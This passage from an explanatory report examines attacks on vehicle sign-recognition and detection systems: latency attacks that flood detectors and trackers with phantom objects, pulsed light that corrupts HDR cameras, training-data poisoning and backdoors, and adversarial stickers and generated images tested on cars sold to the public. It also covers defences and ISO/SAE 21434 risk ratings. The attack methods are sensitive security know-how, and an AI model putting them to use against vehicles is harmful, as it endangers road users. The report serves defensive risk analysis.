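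If ten rectangles surround one stop sign, the first round deletes nine of them and the process ends. If no two rectangles overlap, each round removes only one, and $n$ rectangles require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Eighty rectangles require 3,160 comparisons, and 19,200 require about 184 million. This growth is quadratic, not factorial as Shapira and colleagues describe it. *Overload* (2023), which describes a similar attack, notes that researchers had given this step little attention because it takes negligible time on the powerful graphics processors they use for testing. The step matters more on small computers like those in vehicles.

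Shapira and colleagues designed a single pattern that they could add to any frame. It raises the confidence of thousands of false rectangles just past the threshold and shrinks them so they don't overlap. It can also preserve the detection of real objects, which makes the attack harder to notice. The table shows the results on street images from the Mapillary traffic-sign dataset.

| Image | Rectangles to check | Time to remove duplicates | Original objects still detected |
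|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 40 | 2.1 ms | 100% |
| Pattern that preserves detections | 8,700 | 12.1 ms | 78.1% |
| Pattern for maximum delay | 19,400 | 37 ms | 10% |

On video from the American LISA dataset, the maximum-delay pattern raised the total time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 ms on a Quadro T1000 graphics processor, which slowed the detector from about 40 frames a second to 16. A car moving at 25 m/s travels less than a metre in the extra 37.5 ms, so the missed objects in the last row of the table seem more dangerous than the delay.

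However, the delay can accumulate. A camera that takes 25 frames a second delivers one every 40 ms. If the software processes every frame in order and needs 62.2 ms for each, it falls 22.2 ms further behind with each frame. It starts processing a frame taken after four seconds 2.2 seconds late, and in that time a car moving at 25 m/s travels 55 m. Software that always takes the newest frame avoids the backlog but skips about one frame in three.

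Shapira and colleagues altered image files, and a pattern designed for one version of YOLO did not slow two others. The latency survey describes a later re-test in which Monteuuis and colleagues tried four attacks of this kind, including *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*, on 15 YOLO models. They found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO. They also ran timing tests on seven hardware platforms and concluded that an attacker could not make duplicate removal on a graphics processor exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms, because the detector limits how many rectangles it passes on. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's limit of 25,000 rectangles still allowed delays of about two seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 kept them under half a second.

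### Overloading the tracker

The tracker, which links detections from successive frames, has proved easier to slow. It compares each new detection with each object in its memory, so 300 detections and 20 stored objects take 6,000 comparisons. It also keeps a lost object in memory for a while in case a lorry has briefly hidden it. If it keeps lost objects for 30 frames, 300 phantom objects appearing in new places each frame could fill its memory with up to 9,000 entries, and each frame would then take 2.7 million comparisons.

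In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this weakness by making phantoms appear in one part of the image after another, returning to each part before the tracker discarded the phantoms recorded there. With a common combination of YOLOv5 and a simple tracker, the delay reached 1,082 ms on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, compared with 199 ms for *Phantom Sponges*. They then added delays of this kind to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The car crashed in an average of 95% of runs across two scenarios, a lane change and a junction with stop signs, and never crashed without the attack. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector and altered the image files directly.

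These results depend heavily on hardware and software. Gu and colleagues' survey reports a test of *SlowTrack* with a different detector and tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.9 ms, which would fit easily within the 0.7 seconds of the earlier example if the delays didn't accumulate.

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved the attack from image files to the physical world by projecting patterns onto surfaces in car parks with a projector that cost about $500. They filmed the scenes and ran the recordings through three combinations of detector and tracker on three computers. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, with the tracker accounting for 99% of it. They then added the average delay for the fastest tracker, a little under a second, to a simulated car approaching a stop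 sign. The simulated car violated the stop sign in all ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

Some newer detectors don't need a separate step to remove duplicates. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found that altered images did not noticeably change the speed of three such detectors but still overloaded the tracker behind them. They allowed 33 ms per frame, the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. With colour values changed by at most 8 of 255 steps, the whole process with a widely used tracker took at most 1.47 times as long and met every deadline. Changes of up to 32 steps made another tracker miss every deadline, with a slowdown of up to 13.54 times.

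| Attack | Hardware | Time per frame under attack | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 | 62.2 ms | 1.6 m |
| SlowTrack | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,082 ms | 27 m |
| SlowPerception | Titan V, RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 3090 | 2.5 s on average | 61 m |
| TrackFlood, small changes | Jetson AGX Orin | under 33 ms | under 0.8 m |

The studies tested research software that tracks cars and pedestrians. A flood of phantom pedestrians might not affect a production car that reads signs with a separate program on its own processor, but none of these experiments tested such a car.

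### Blinding the camera

A bright enough light overwhelms a camera's sensor and turns part of the picture white. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test with a real stop sign ten metres from a camera. The researchers placed the laser of a commercial rangefinder just below the sign and pointed it at the camera. The detector missed the sign, but with high-dynamic-range imaging (HDR) switched on, it found the sign with 98.95% confidence, compared with 99.96% without the laser.

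HDR cameras often take several photographs of a scene in quick succession, with different exposure times, and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones preserve it in dark areas. The merging relies on the assumption that the light stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) presents FLASH, an attack that uses pulsed light to break this assumption.

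Suppose a camera combines exposures of 0.8 and 50 ms, and a lamp gives a very short flash every 10 ms. The long exposure catches five flashes. The short one lasts 1/62.5 as long, so the merging software is designed for it to contain 1/62.5 as much light, equivalent to 0.08 of a flash. Instead, it catches either no flash or a whole one, which is 12.5 times too much light. The two exposures then give different estimates of the scene's brightness, and the result depends on how the software merges them, which manufacturers keep secret.

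Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras in a dim room, with a 2-watt lamp two metres away. They compared each camera's pictures under FLASH with those under steady light and under flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
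| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% |

These percentages overstate the effect because the steady lamp lit up the dark room. The Wyze camera's median brightness was 11.2 without a lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 under FLASH. The attack therefore mostly removed the brightness the lamp should have added, and left the picture only slightly darker than with no lamp. It still disrupted the camera, which switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the 20 trials under other lighting. The results for the camera without HDR suggest that merging exposures does not explain all of the darkening.

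The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs OpenPilot software to add driver assistance to ordinary cars. With the device in a parked car and the lamp three metres ahead, a traffic cone appeared at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign did not darken in any frame, although glare and lens flare appeared around it. OpenPilot's display also stopped showing either a clear path or a blocked one, but Domeke and colleagues could not tell which part of the software was responsible. They did not test whether a sign recogniser could still read the sign.

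Range also limits the attack. In simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about ten metres and was weak in daylight. A car at 25 m/s covers ten metres in 0.4 seconds, and its recogniser has usually had many chances to read a sign before that. A car that remembers signs until it has passed them would also keep the earlier reading.

As a defence, the software can compare the exposures before merging them and leave out any that don't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, this detected every corrupted exposure and cut the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. The unoptimised prototype took an extra 109 ms per picture, longer than the 40 ms between frames at 25 frames a second, so the recogniser would receive its pictures late. Sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment avoid this weakness.

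### Degrading every answer

In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data to make the model unreliable on ordinary signs. This usually takes much more access to the data than a backdoor does. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments on a simpler, two-class model, in which an attacker had to change about 40% of the labels at random to degrade it, or 30% when choosing examples that the model classified confidently. The same shares of the German benchmark's roughly 39,200 training images would be about 15,700 and 11,800 images. The *Checkerboard* backdoor needed only 20 images in a training set of similar size.

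A backdoor uses a mark that appears nowhere else in the training set, so a few images are enough to teach the model to link it to the attacker's chosen label. Degrading the whole recogniser takes many more images, because the attacker has to outweigh hundreds of correctly labelled stop signs and then do the same for each of the other 42 classes.

With so many classes, changing labels at random is an especially weak attack. If the attacker changes 40% of the labels and spreads them evenly across the wrong classes, 60% of stop signs still have the right label and each wrong label gets less than 1%. A model that learns these proportions still classifies stop signs correctly, but with only about 60% confidence, because that value minimises the average training penalty. A dashboard that requires 80% confidence would then not display the sign. To push confidence below 80% this way, the attacker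 would have to change more than a fifth of the labels, or over 7,800 images.

A manufacturer would probably notice such a drop in its accuracy tests and keep the previous version of the model in its cars. The attack would then waste a training run and delay an update, without affecting anyone on the road. The risk is greater if a model keeps learning from new road images and the manufacturer doesn't retest it before use. Papernot and colleagues note that such continuous training often gives attackers more opportunities to poison the data.

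### Forcing the car to stop

An attacker can put a car out of service even while its recogniser, camera and computer are all working. Papernot and colleagues' example of halted motorway traffic, mentioned earlier, is an attack of this kind. The attacker doesn't have to fool many cars. If a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, one car that blocks it for ten minutes holds up about 300 others.

An attacker can force a car to stop by making it detect a hazard that isn't there. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks that use electronic displays to show false pedestrians, vehicles or signs, which can trigger emergency braking. This is primarily a failure of integrity, because the car has accepted false information, and better recognition could prevent it.

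The other way is to make the car unsure. Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) give the example of a roadside object that is hard to identify, which might send a driverless car into a safety mode and make it pull over. The object really is strange, and the car follows its rules for situations it doesn't understand. Because the car hasn't misread anything, a more accurate sign classifier would not help much, so the defence has to come from the rules themselves.

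### Limits, timers and other sources

The simplest protection against late answers is a time limit. If the detector has not finished after 40 ms, the software abandons the frame and starts on the next. Shapira and colleagues object that this can help the attacker. Their pattern raised the average processing time to 62.2 ms, so a 40 ms limit would discard most or all of the attacked frames, leaving the car with few or no answers.

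Limiting the amount of work is better. If the detector keeps only the 1,000 most confident rectangles, removing duplicates takes at most 499,500 comparisons instead of 184 million. The phantoms in *Phantom Sponges* mostly need to be just above the 25% confidence threshold, so the detector would probably keep a nearby stop sign with 90% confidence but might drop a distant one with 30%. An attacker who knew about the limit could also try to create phantoms with higher confidence.

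The limit also has to be in the right place. According to the latency survey, one popular setting restricts how many detections leave the duplicate-removal step, which does not reduce the work inside it. The setting does protect the tracker from receiving too many detections at once, although phantoms can still build up in the tracker's memory over several frames. In the TrackFlood experiments, Gu and colleagues limited the tracker's workload directly, which largely restored normal speed but discarded a significant number of genuine detections. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains the detector itself to resist latency attacks.

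A watchdog is a separate timer that monitors a regular signal from the recogniser. If the signal stops, it can restart the program or alert the car's other systems. It detects a frozen or badly delayed recogniser, but not a dark picture or a poor answer that arrives on time. Domeke and colleagues warn that a car may continue to rely on a corrupted camera feed if the data have the right format and nothing reports a fault. The car also needs to check the picture itself, for example for sudden changes in brightness or contrast.

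Other sensors can only partly replace a failed camera. Radar and lidar can still find a pedestrian or a stationary car, but they can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. A second camera can, if the attacker's light doesn't reach it. For signs, the stored map is the most useful backup, because a roadside attacker can't blind it or slow it down.

### The price of caution

When these backups fail or disagree, the car has to act under uncertainty. It can continue, slow down, ask the driver to take over, pull over, or stop where it is. Suppose one in 100 uncertain situations involves a real danger, ignoring a danger causes 1,000 units of harm on average, and an unnecessary stop causes 5. Continuing then causes 10 units of harm on average, more than an unnecessary stop does, so the car should stop.

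An attacker can change this calculation by creating false alarms. If there are nine of these for every natural one, only one doubtful situation in 1,000 hides a danger, and the expected loss from continuing falls to 1, which is less than the expected loss from stopping. But if the manufacturer responds by making its cars ignore doubt, an attacker could blind the camera in front of a real stop sign and send the car through the junction. Stopping when in doubt protects people from a missed sign, but it lets an attacker halt the car.

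Slowing down is often the best compromise. In the earlier example, a car at 25 m/s had 0.7 seconds to spare before it had to brake for a stop sign 80 m away. At half that speed, its braking distance falls from 62.5 to 15.6 m, and it has about 5.2 seconds to spare. That is longer than the average delay in the projector attack and gives the camera time to recover or the driver time to respond. The attacker can still cause a traffic jam, but a slow car on a motorway is usually less dangerous than a stationary one if it slows gradually and warns the traffic behind.

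## Testing sign attacks on cars sold to the public

Few of the success rates given so far come from cars on sale. McAfee's strip of tape fooled two Teslas but failed on a newer camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on current cars. They distinguish hiding attacks, which make a real sign go undetected, from appearing attacks, which make the system detect a sign that isn't there. The distinction matters more in a real car than in the laboratory, because the car stores the signs it has detected.

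### Two successes in thirty

The team tested four recent car models against three hiding attacks from earlier papers, using a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. The pattern for each attack is designed on a surrogate, or substitute, model. The team used two surrogates per attack, so each sign had six altered versions. They drove each car towards each altered sign three times, at about 5 mph, on the roof of a car park.

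With four cars and two signs, there were 48 possible combinations of attack, car and sign. The team tested 30, presumably because not every car reads both signs. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

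Three runs are too few to tell much about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. But the 28 combinations that failed add up to 84 runs without a success. If the runs were independent, an average success rate above about 3.5% would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Repeated drives past the same printed pattern are not really independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger, but it is still far too small to explain the gap to 51.6%.

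The 84 failures also help to rule out accidents as the cause of the two successes. Cars sometimes misread signs that nobody has attacked, and in Thatcham's road test the worst car showed the wrong limit at about a quarter of the places where the limit changed. A car that missed a quarter of the signs on the roof would have produced about 21 apparent successes in those 84 runs, but there were none.

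UC Irvine (2025), where the team did the work, announced the study as the first demonstration that coloured stickers on signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, and a co-author mentioned Waymo's robotaxis and the millions of Teslas on the road. The announcement is right that some attacks worked on some vehicles and that the materials are cheap. But it gives little indication that 28 of the 30 hiding combinations failed, and the results concern consumer cars, not robotaxis.

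The low average doesn't show that the cars are safe from sign attacks either. The team used only transfer attacks, with patterns designed on surrogate models that are now old. An attacker who had extracted a car's own model, or who owned the same car and could keep trying new patterns on it, might do much better. McAfee found its strip of tape partly by trial on the car itself. The team also did not name the cars, so outsiders can't tell whether several of them use the same supplier's camera. If they do, testing the four cars amounts to fewer than four independent tests.

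### A memory that lasts a minute

Wang and colleagues suspect that spatial memorisation, the cars' long memory for signs, is one major reason for the failures. To test for it, they let each car detect a sign and then hid the sign. Three of the four cars still had it in memory 60 seconds later. Ordinary tracking can't account for this, because at 25 frames a second the cars had kept the sign through 1,500 frames that didn't show it.

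The design makes sense for ordinary driving. A car in a queue at a junction may have a lorry between it and the stop sign for a minute, and the sign applies the whole time. But it changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose the car has $n$ separate moments at which it could detect a sign, and that the attack works at each of them with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the car remembers any detection, a hiding attack has to work at every moment, while an appearing attack has to work only once:

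$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table compares a strong hiding attack with a weak appearing attack.

| Detection moments, $n$ | Hiding succeeds, $p = 0.9$ | Appearing succeeds, $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With ten moments, the weak attack is already more likely to succeed than the strong one. With 50, a hiding attack needs a 98.6% chance of working at each moment to have an even chance overall, while an appearing attack needs only 1.4%. Wang, the study's lead author, told UC Irvine that the memory makes a sign harder to hide but makes spoofing a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

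The low speed of the test probably made the hiding attacks less effective. If a camera can first read a sign from 30 metres away, a car at 5 mph takes about 13 seconds to reach the sign and captures about 335 frames of it. At 50 km/h, the car takes just over two seconds and captures 54 frames. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, and motion blur may spoil some of them, though blur may also spoil the attacker's pattern. The same stickers could therefore work better on an ordinary street than they did on the roof, but measuring the difference would require tests at higher speeds.

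### Counting detections instead of frames

The formulas depend on what counts as a detection. If one frame is enough, $n$ is the number of frames. But trackers commonly discard isolated detections, and a car might store a sign only after detecting it in three successive frames. Over ten independent frames, an appearing attack that works in 10% of frames then succeeds only 0.7% of the time, because it rarely works three times in a row. A hiding attack that works in 90% of frames succeeds 99.3% of the time, because it rarely fails three times in a row.

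A small change in the rule for storing a sign therefore reverses the advantage. The memory favours the appearing attack only if the car stores signs readily, and manufacturers don't publish their rules. Waiting for a third frame takes only about a tenth of a second at 25 frames a second. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, European approval rules require the system to display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, so it can use all the frames captured on the approach before deciding.

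Real frames are also far from independent. Two frames taken 40 milliseconds apart show the same sticker from almost the same distance and angle in the same light, so an attack that works in one will usually work in the other. If an attack worked in either every frame of a drive or none, the number of frames would make no difference. The strong hiding attack would then succeed on 90% of drives instead of 35%, and the weak appearing attack on 10% instead of 65%. A real approach to a sign falls between this extreme and full independence, with perhaps a handful of effectively independent frames among dozens.

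An attack's average success rate across frames can also mislead because it ignores distance. A pattern might hide a sign in every frame within 20 metres and in no frame beyond that. If a car approaches from 30 metres at constant speed, the pattern works in two-thirds of the frames, which a paper could report as a good result. But it never works against a car that remembers signs, because the car has already stored the sign during the first ten metres.

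For these reasons Wang and colleagues replaced the usual success rates with their own measures, which model mathematically how the memory affects an attack's success against the whole system. They re-examined existing attacks with these measures and made seven observations, some of which contradict claims in the original papers.

The simple formula shows roughly how much such a correction can matter. The basic version of GhostStripe, which uses a flickering lamp, made a research classifier misread a stop sign in 81.5% of frames. If the car had ten independent chances to read the sign, it would fail to read "stop" throughout the approach only 13% of the time. The correction would make no difference to an attack that works in every frame, such as the cardboard shadow that fooled a classifier in all 220 frames of a video.

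An attack that turns a stop sign into a speed limit is both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The memory makes the appearing part easier, because the car has to read the false limit only once, but it makes the hiding part harder, because the car must never read "stop". If the car reads both signs, the outcome depends on how the software resolves the conflict, and a cautious design would keep the stop sign.

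### Poor transfer or good memory?

The 6.67% could mean either that the patterns hardly affected the cars' models, or that they worked in most frames but failed overall because the memory retained the sign from the other frames. The difference matters for safety because, in the second case, a slightly better pattern could succeed much more often, since $p^n$ rises steeply as $p$ approaches one.

The results on the roof don't show whether transfer or a long memory explains why the attacks failed completely in 28 combinations and succeeded completely in two. Each pattern may simply work on a given model or not, but a long memory can also produce all-or-nothing results. If a pattern has to work at all 50 independent moments, one that works 90% of the time at each moment almost always fails, while one that works 99.9% of the time succeeds on 95% of drives. To tell the explanations apart, the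 team would need to know in how many frames the car's model missed the sign, and the dashboard doesn't show that.

Later evidence suggests that poor transfer between detectors explains much of this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an older appearing attack, SIB, on eight detectors. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of simulated scenes on YOLOv3, the detector its designers had used, but in less than 5% on most of the others, and it averaged 17.0% over all eight. These tests used pictures pasted onto backgrounds, so memory played no part in the results. If hiding patterns transfer as badly, memory may have done little to protect the cars tested on the roof.

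### A picture that two cars took for a sign

Ma and colleagues, who include members of the earlier team, then built DiffSign, an appearing attack that does transfer. It steers a text-to-image generator towards pictures that a detector classifies as a particular sign but a person sees as a logo or graffiti. An attacker could display such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

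The attack uses images that detectors often recognise as stop signs but most people don't. When Ma and colleagues left the lettering out of their generated stop signs, 19% of viewers recognised a stop sign, while detectors did in 82% of cases. When they left shape, colour, text and pattern out of the description, the figures were 16% and 54%.

They tested the pictures on two production cars from leading brands, using a 5 km/h limit and a "children crossing" sign. One of the cars doesn't read stop signs. They drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with the picture straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After every run they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that a sign left in memory from one run couldn't count as a success in the next. The false sign appeared on the display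 in 97% of runs.

This is the strongest result so far against cars on sale, and it fits the argument about memory but doesn't prove it. If the car needs only one detection, ten independent moments with a 30% chance each give a 97% chance of success. The car's model may therefore detect a pictured sign in any single frame much less often than the headline figure suggests. Requiring several successive detections might stop some of these attacks.

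The experiment recorded only what the car displayed. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and the older attacks never did. They attributed the difference to range, since SIB began to work about 15 metres from the car, too late to affect its decisions, while DiffSign worked from 30 metres. It is therefore a little harder for an appearing attack to succeed than $1-(1-p)^n$ implies, because the one detection has to come early enough to affect what the car does.

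The pictures were less conspicuous than most of the older attacks, but a majority of the 121 people asked still found them odd. Only 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, and 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. Like the earlier team, Ma and colleagues withheld the names of the brands, so no outside group can repeat the test on the same cars. Their test used a new attack, a different aim and other signs, so it is a follow-up to the roof test, not a replication. Nobody seems to have independently repeated the test of the 30 hiding combinations.

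### Hiding something for long enough

To defeat the memory, a hiding attack has to last for the whole approach. *AdvSerial* (2026) presents an attack that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras, and measures its persistence by counting how many frames in a row the detector misses them. On an older version of YOLO, the median run was about 11 frames and the longest about 29, or 0.4 and 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. A stop sign would have to stay hidden for all 54 frames of the 50 km/h approach, about twice the longest run.

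The attack scored 89.46% on the study's measure of tracking success against a tracker that depends heavily on the detector's latest output, but only 29.23% against one that draws on earlier frames. The second tracker's use of the past is much weaker than a car's minute-long memory of a sign, so the result supports the idea that memory protects against attacks that hide signs. It also gives attackers a target to train for, which is long unbroken runs of success instead of a high average.

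*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that places a small display of near-infrared lights, invisible to people, in front of a real sign. In physical tests at 5 to 20 metres, a 20 cm display misled research classifiers at every distance tested, while a 10 cm version became similarly effective only from 10 metres outwards. For planting a false reading, weakness close to the sign is less of a handicap than weakness far away. But the classifiers read every image correctly when the display was off, so a car that saw the sign even briefly before the attacker switched the display on would have the correct reading in memory. The tests did not include a car on sale.

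### On public roads

No one seems to have documented a malicious use of an adversarial pattern against a car's sign recogniser on a public road. People have tampered with signs in simpler ways. In September 2026 someone in Haldensleben, in eastern Germany, replaced a 50 km/h sign with one for 70. 24matins' *En Allemagne, un faux panneau fait annuler 400 verbalisations* (2026) reports that the town cancelled 400 speeding fines, including those of drivers who had exceeded 70. The police did not know whether the swap was a joke, a protest or vandalism. Whoever did it faces up to two years in prison.

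Drivers could not tell the swapped sign from a real one, and a recogniser that read "70" would have been working correctly. For an attacker who only wants faster traffic, swapping a sign is more effective than adding a sticker, because a swapped sign works on every car and every driver, needs no surrogate model, and would take precedence over the map under European rules. An adversarial pattern is the better choice only when the attacker wants to fool cars without people noticing.

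Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man in Denver has been blocking Waymo robotaxis with his own car, placing traffic cones around them and throwing eggs. The recogniser identifies the cones correctly, but the software treats them as marking an area it must not enter, so the car stays put and is out of service. He did this seven times in October 2026, and Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage.

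The absence of reported pattern attacks is weak evidence that there have been none. A driver whose car misses a doctored sign will probably blame the car, with good reason, because cars also make such mistakes without an attack. Thatcham's testers several times saw cars report speed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph. Antipov (2026), in *Красные огни мигали, знак «Стоп» был поднят*, reports that a Waymo robotaxi also drove past a raised stop sign with flashing red lights, and that US authorities are to examine 2,895 vehicles after a software correction failed. A single successful sticker attack would be hard to distinguish from such failures unless somebody inspected the sign.

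Attackers may also have little to gain. The Drive argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car will still sense cross traffic and brake. This is reasonable for a robotaxi with lidar and a clear view of the junction, but the argument is weaker where a building hides the other road, or for a car that only displays signs. It doesn't apply to a hidden speed limit sign, because sensing cross traffic doesn't tell the car the limit.

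### Is a hidden sign a wrong answer or a missing one?

A hiding attack, in which stickers stop the recogniser from detecting a sign, can be classed as a failure of either integrity or availability. Stickers that turn "stop" into "45" cause an integrity failure because the output is false. The output of a hiding attack could also be called false, since an empty list of signs implies that there are none. But the attack could also be seen as a failure of availability, because the driver loses access to information, as if the camera had been covered. Gupta and Passerone describe patches that make a vision system "misclassify or overlook road objects", treating both as results of the same kind of attack.

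The choice affects which protections a manufacturer adds. A manufacturer that treats the hidden sign as missing information would add the usual protections against outages, such as a watchdog timer, a spare camera and a map to use when the camera fails. The stickers defeat most of these protections. A watchdog timer misses wrong answers that arrive on time, a spare camera sees the same stickers, and the software never consults the map because the main camera hasn't failed.

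A manufacturer that treats the detector's empty list as a possibly false answer will compare it with the map all the time. It will measure how often the detector misses altered signs. It might also keep candidates that fall just below the confidence threshold and check them again if the map shows a sign at the same place. This manufacturer will catch the attack, while one that uses the same map only during a fault will miss it.

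Integrity is therefore the better classification when the recogniser reports an empty scene without indicating a fault. If it reports that it has no usable image, as it might when the camera is blinded, availability fits better, and the car can slow down or prompt the driver to take over. The defender's main concern is whether the car detects that something is missing. A driver who gets no warning suffers a loss of availability either way, so a careful analyst would record that as the consequence.

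Spatial memorisation protects availability because the car retains a sign's message after the camera loses sight of the sign. It also puts integrity at risk, because the car retains a false sign's message in the same way. Requiring several detections before storing a sign reduces that risk, but the car may then miss a real sign that the camera saw only briefly.

Filters that look for suspicious patterns face the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues tried three of them against DiffSign. The most effective, NutNet, cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs, so installing it would have the same effect as a hiding attack on nearly every sign. NAPGuard interfered least with genuine signs, leaving 97% detectable, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

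A better compromise might vary the rule by sign. A false stop sign can cause a rear-end collision and a missed one can cause a crash at the junction, so a car could store a stop sign after few detections but brake gently unless the map or a closer view confirms it. It could accept a lower speed limit readily and require more evidence for a higher one. It could also drop a stored sign that it fails to detect again at close range, which would remove many false ones. But an attacker whose stickers work only at close range, and so fail against the sign memory in today's cars, could then make the car drop a real stop sign just before it reached the stop line.

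## Rating the attacks in a vehicle risk assessment

Carmakers' engineers have to rank threats before researchers have tried every attack on every car. The industry's standard for this work is ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Its central procedure is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers name an asset, consider what would happen if it lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and estimate how hard it would be for an attacker to cause that loss.

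### From an asset to a risk value

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes the steps of a vehicle risk assessment. Engineers list the assets and write damage scenarios, which describe the harm to road users if an asset loses one of its properties. They rate this harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same loss, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest.

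Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard includes an example matrix, and automation software such as the tool in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) follows it. A negligible impact always gives a risk of 1.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
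| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Engineers may choose how to rate feasibility, and the standard gives three example methods. The most detailed one adds up points for what the attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
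| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Finally, the engineers decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. If they share it, or retain it because of an assumption, they record their reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which they can review later.

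### Three illustrative ratings

Suppose a car brakes automatically for stop signs. The table rates three threats to its sign recogniser, each under two assumptions. The ratings are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones. The points follow the order of the factors above.

| Threat | Assumption | Impact | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied model | Nobody has published a method | Major | 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27 | Very low | 1 |
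| Copied model | A published method exists | Major | 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11 | High | 4 |
| Sticker on a stop sign | A sticker designed on a public model works | Severe | 4 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 11 | High | 5 |
| Sticker on a stop sign | The attacker needs months of trials on the same car | Severe | 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 24 | Low | 3 |
| Backdoored update | The attacker poisons images the manufacturer gets from outside | Severe | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17 | Medium | 4 |
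| Backdoored update | The attacker has to break into the update server | Severe | 17 + 8 + 11 + 10 + 4 = 50 | Very low | 2 |

Copying the model breaches the confidentiality of its parameters. The standard rates harm to road users, who lose nothing when a competitor copies the model, so on a strict reading the impact is negligible and the risk is 1 under either assumption. Breier and Hou note that a company may add impact categories for its own assets. The table rates the impact as "major" on the assumption that this company has done so. The thief works on a computer from a scrapyard, undisturbed and with no time limit. Once somebody publishes a working method, as the Berlin team did for Tesla's computer, a later attacker may need a week instead of six months, and the risk rises from 1 to 4 without any change to the car.

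The sticker breaches the integrity of the recogniser's output, and the damage scenario is a car that drives through a junction without stopping. The attack's rating depends on how often it works, which the points don't measure. A sticker that fools one car in fifteen takes as much time, skill and equipment to make as one that fools them all. Most transferred stickers failed on cars sold to the public, so engineers have to convert that failure rate into effort, for example by assuming that the attacker buys the same model of car and tries one pattern after another. That assumption lowers the risk from 5 to 3, and one more point for effort would lower it to 2. Evidence like McAfee's strip of tape would raise it back to 5 if it concerned the camera in this car.

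The backdoored update breaches the integrity of the stored model. If both paths are open, the easier one sets the risk, which is 4. A manufacturer that collects and labels all its own images closes the easier path, which lowers the risk to 2. Poisoned data alone has been found to be an unreliable way to plant a backdoor in a detector. If that means the attacker needs six months instead of one, the total rises from 17 to 30 and feasibility falls to very low.

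The three threats also need different treatments. The manufacturer might retain the risk of a copied model, or reduce it by keeping the keys in more secure hardware. It could reduce the risk from stickers by checking the recogniser's output against a map. To address backdoors, it could test the models it buys and share liability with their suppliers. If it retains the sticker risk because published attacks rarely transfer, it should record that reason as a claim and review it whenever a better attack appears.

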